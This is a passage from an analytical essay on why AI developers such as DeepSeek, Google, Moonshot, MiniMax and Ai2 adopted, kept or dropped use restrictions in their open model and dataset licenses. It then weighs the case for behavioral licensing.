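In the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind claims only "the same rigorous safety evaluations" for Gemma 4 as for Google's proprietary Gemini models. This isn't necessarily a lower standard, since Google may have made its Gemini evaluations stricter in the meantime. But the card's safety section describes no new measure to replace the bans. It reports that Gemma 4 produced much less harmful content than Gemma 3, but that result describes the released model, not one that an attacker has retrained.

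DeepSeek announced its policy for deciding whether to release weights almost two years after it dropped its list of banned uses. OpenAI relied on testing instead of bans, but it had no list to replace. Neither case gives much support to the idea that new safety measures made the old bans unnecessary.

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer, suspected early on that some developers used these licenses to feel or appear blameless. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell pointed out that the flow-down clause in the BigScience template doesn't make clear who may enforce the bans, and doesn't clearly require anyone to do so.

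According to Mitchell, a developer that seriously wanted to stop abuse could write a license requiring companies that pass on the model to enforce the bans and report suspected violations to the original developer. The license could also let victims sue. DeepSeek and Google similarly required companies that passed on their models to include the use restrictions, but their licenses had none of these other measures.

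That fits the reputation explanation, but it also fits the commercial one, because stricter duties would have driven away more customers. A developer's motive also doesn't determine whether a ban works. Mitchell thought a credible legal threat could deter people who can be found and held to account, and it could do so even if the developer mostly wanted to look responsible.

Concern about liability better explains why developers adopt use restrictions than why they drop them. When DeepSeek and Google dropped theirs, they gave up a possible defense against lawsuits over other people's misuse of their newer models.

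A developer might also object to use restrictions on principle. Slashdot reported in 2026 that the Free Software Foundation calls Responsible AI Licenses unethical. Google's language about autonomy comes closest to this view, but Google kept use restrictions on its medical models, which a company opposed to them on principle would be unlikely to do.

### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 is a better test of how much a developer values use restrictions than DeepSeek's or Google's change. A company that adopts the MIT License has to give up its bans to get the standard wording. Moonshot had already given up the standard wording to charge large hosting companies, so it could have banned misuse in another sentence or two, but it added only a duty to obey the law.

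Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 license had no such duty, so the company evidently considered users' conduct when it wrote the new one. It probably left out a list of bans on purpose.

The model shows why this is more informative. Suppose customers already have to read an unfamiliar license, so adding a ban would cost Moonshot only another $100,000 in lost business. If Moonshot would bear 5% of the harm, it should add any ban that it expects to prevent more than $2 million of harm. Leaving the ban out would then show that Moonshot expected it to prevent at most $2 million of harm, compared with the limit of $60 million in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented.

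But the extra cost might be much higher than $100,000. K3's revenue conditions affect only large companies, and a small software firm can read the license once and see that it is far below the thresholds. A ban on misuse would apply to that firm, all its customers, and even a bank that uses K3 only internally, which the license exempts from the revenue conditions. If the ban were vague, their lawyers would have the same trouble with it as with Google's old terms.

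Some licenses do discourage companies from using a model. In a 2025 post that Willison quotes, Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that certain licenses were likely to keep an IT department from approving a model. If a vague ban would cost Moonshot $2 million, leaving it out would show only that the company expected the ban to prevent less than $40 million of harm.

Moonshot could have avoided most of this cost with a narrow ban, such as one on using K3 to make biological weapons, which would worry almost no honest customer. But making biological weapons is already a crime in most countries, so the license's requirement that users obey the law covers it. A ban on military work or automated lending decisions would go further than the law, but it would also exclude paying customers. The bans that add the most to existing law therefore tend to lose the company the most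 business.

There are exceptions, such as a ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent. Some countries still allow people to make such images, and few respectable companies would object to the ban. Moonshot left out even a term like that, which is the best evidence in any of these licenses that a developer saw little value in writing bans, whether for itself, the public, or both.

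Moonshot's revenue conditions don't show how valuable a dropped use restriction was, because Moonshot keeps the money those conditions bring in. It might accept losing $3 million in business for a term that earns it $5 million in fees, but refuse the same loss for a use restriction that saves other people $10 million.

MiniMax, by contrast, kept a list of banned uses even when it loosened its commercial terms. Like Moonshot, it is a Chinese developer of large open models, and the two companies faced much the same market. If the whole industry had learned that bans were worthless, MiniMax would probably have dropped them too.

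Still, MiniMax's choice doesn't show that the bans work. Users complained much more about the commercial terms, so MiniMax had little reason to remove the bans. It may have kept them to protect its reputation or because nobody asked it to reconsider them.

### A nonprofit that gave up its restrictions

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, had much less revenue at stake than these companies. In 2023 it created its own ImpACT licenses and planned to use them first for OLMo, its open language model. Ai2's general counsel, Jennifer Dumas, led the project, as GeekWire reports in *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*.

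Ai2 put more thought into these licenses than DeepSeek seems to have put into its own. Lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined what people could share:

| Rating | Share the original | Share a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | No | Yes |
| High | No | No |

Everyone had to follow a list of use restrictions, whatever the rating. People who shared a derivative had to pass the restrictions on, and for some ratings they also had to publish a short report on how they had made it and what it was for. If someone broke the restrictions and didn't fix the problem within 30 days, AI2 could name the violator publicly, a penalty it could impose without going to court.

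Ai2 released Dolma, the text on which it trained OLMo, under an ImpACT license in August 2023. When it released OLMo in February 2024, it put the code and weights under Apache 2.0, according to *OLMo* (2024), the paper introducing the model. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, noted that the dataset was still under ImpACT. For about two months, the training text carried use restrictions that the model did not.

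Under the ImpACT license, a model trained on Dolma was a derivative of Dolma, so an outside group that trained its own model on the data would have had to pass on restrictions that Ai2 didn't impose on OLMo's users.

On 15 April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard data license that requires little more than attribution. In *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 explained that researchers had used the dataset in ways it hadn't expected, such as training multilingual models and working out what data closed models had learned from. Their feedback had persuaded Ai2 that this work needed "a more flexible license".

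Ai2's explanation is similar to DeepSeek's and Google's, though Ai2 was trying to help researchers rather than win customers. It suggests that restrictions make people less likely to use a developer's work, which is a drawback even for a developer with little to sell. "Bad for business" is therefore too narrow a description of what developers wanted to avoid.

Ai2 didn't claim that the restrictions had failed. It repeated its commitment to responsible AI and said it had removed personal information and hateful content from the data, though it admitted that the technology for doing this was imperfect.

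A nonprofit like Ai2 may give more weight than a company to harm suffered by strangers, so its decision to drop a restriction is better evidence that the restriction seemed to do little good relative to its drawbacks. But this restriction applied to a dataset, Dolma, and probably had less misuse to prevent than a restriction on a model would. A fraudster can use a finished model at once, whereas turning a large collection of text into a model takes a lot of money and skill. Ai2's explanation doesn't cover its more revealing decision to release OLMo's weights without the license it had designed for them.

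McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Dolma's new license enabled Ai2 to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. The dates don't support this for the first OLMo, which had been available under Apache 2.0 since February 2024, before Dolma's license changed.

### The case for behavioral licensing

The researchers who defend use restrictions have an argument that the debate over weapons and fraud tends to obscure. A developer knows the weaknesses of its own model and can forbid uses for which the model is unsafe. Contractor and colleagues worked through several examples based on technical information that IBM had published about its models:

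- An image-captioning model always produced a description, even of objects it had never seen in training. Its license could forbid people to use it as a visual aid for the blind.
- A weather model had learned only from data on the northeastern United States and did very badly elsewhere. Its license could forbid forecasts for other places.
- A model that judged the tone of a text couldn't handle sarcasm. Its license could require human help with informal writing.

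No legislature will pass a law about one captioning model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about an error-prone translation model, which may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents. It is hard to write a general law that draws this line for every model.

Restrictions based on a model's known weaknesses don't depend much on enforcement, because most people who use a captioning model to help the blind want it to work. A model card could give the same warning without a legal obligation, but a company whose lawyers review every license might take a binding term more seriously. DeepSeek and Google had mostly banned general categories of conduct, so their decisions to drop those bans provide little evidence about the value of such restrictions.

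Against deliberate misuse, Contractor and colleagues rely on the threat of lawsuits and on the norms that licenses may establish. But they concede that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced", and that unenforced ones may become "ethics washing", in which a developer displays its principles without acting on them.

They also recognize that a ban can be too vague to work. The license for JSON, a widely used data format, requires the software to be used "for Good, not Evil". They point out that most users can convince themselves that they aren't doing evil.

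They suggested helping developers who can't afford lawsuits by having volunteers keep public lists of violations and pro bono lawyers bring cases for several developers at once. Years later, McDuff and colleagues still found tools for tracking license compliance "severely lacking". Software can find copies of restricted code, but it is much worse at detecting how people use it.

The defenders have made more progress on cost. Their proposed tool for assembling licenses went online in March 2024 with ten required bans and fifteen optional ones, and people used it to make 308 licenses in about 14 months. No optional ban appeared in more than a quarter of them, which suggests that a short common list would satisfy many developers. But the tool's users already wanted restrictions, so their choices don't show whether a company like DeepSeek would have kept a standard list.

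McDuff and colleagues' explanation for DeepSeek's move to the MIT License was that developers care about how people use their models but struggle with the uncertainty that bans create, especially when the wording isn't standard and no court has tested it. They didn't conclude that DeepSeek had found its bans useless. DeepSeek had also complained about non-standard licenses, though it didn't mention courts.

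Neither side has measured how much harm the restrictions prevent. For the 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four experienced developers who had released projects under these licenses and asked, among other things, what the restrictions would achieve. In the published answers, the developers discussed why they wanted restrictions and how hard it was to write them, with one saying that licensing was "not our expertise", but none described a case in which a restriction had stopped someone.

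The large counts of models with use restrictions show how many developers chose the licenses, not how many users obeyed them. McDuff and colleagues want better tracking tools partly for this reason. They warn that without such tools, cynicism about the licenses might grow and violations might increase.
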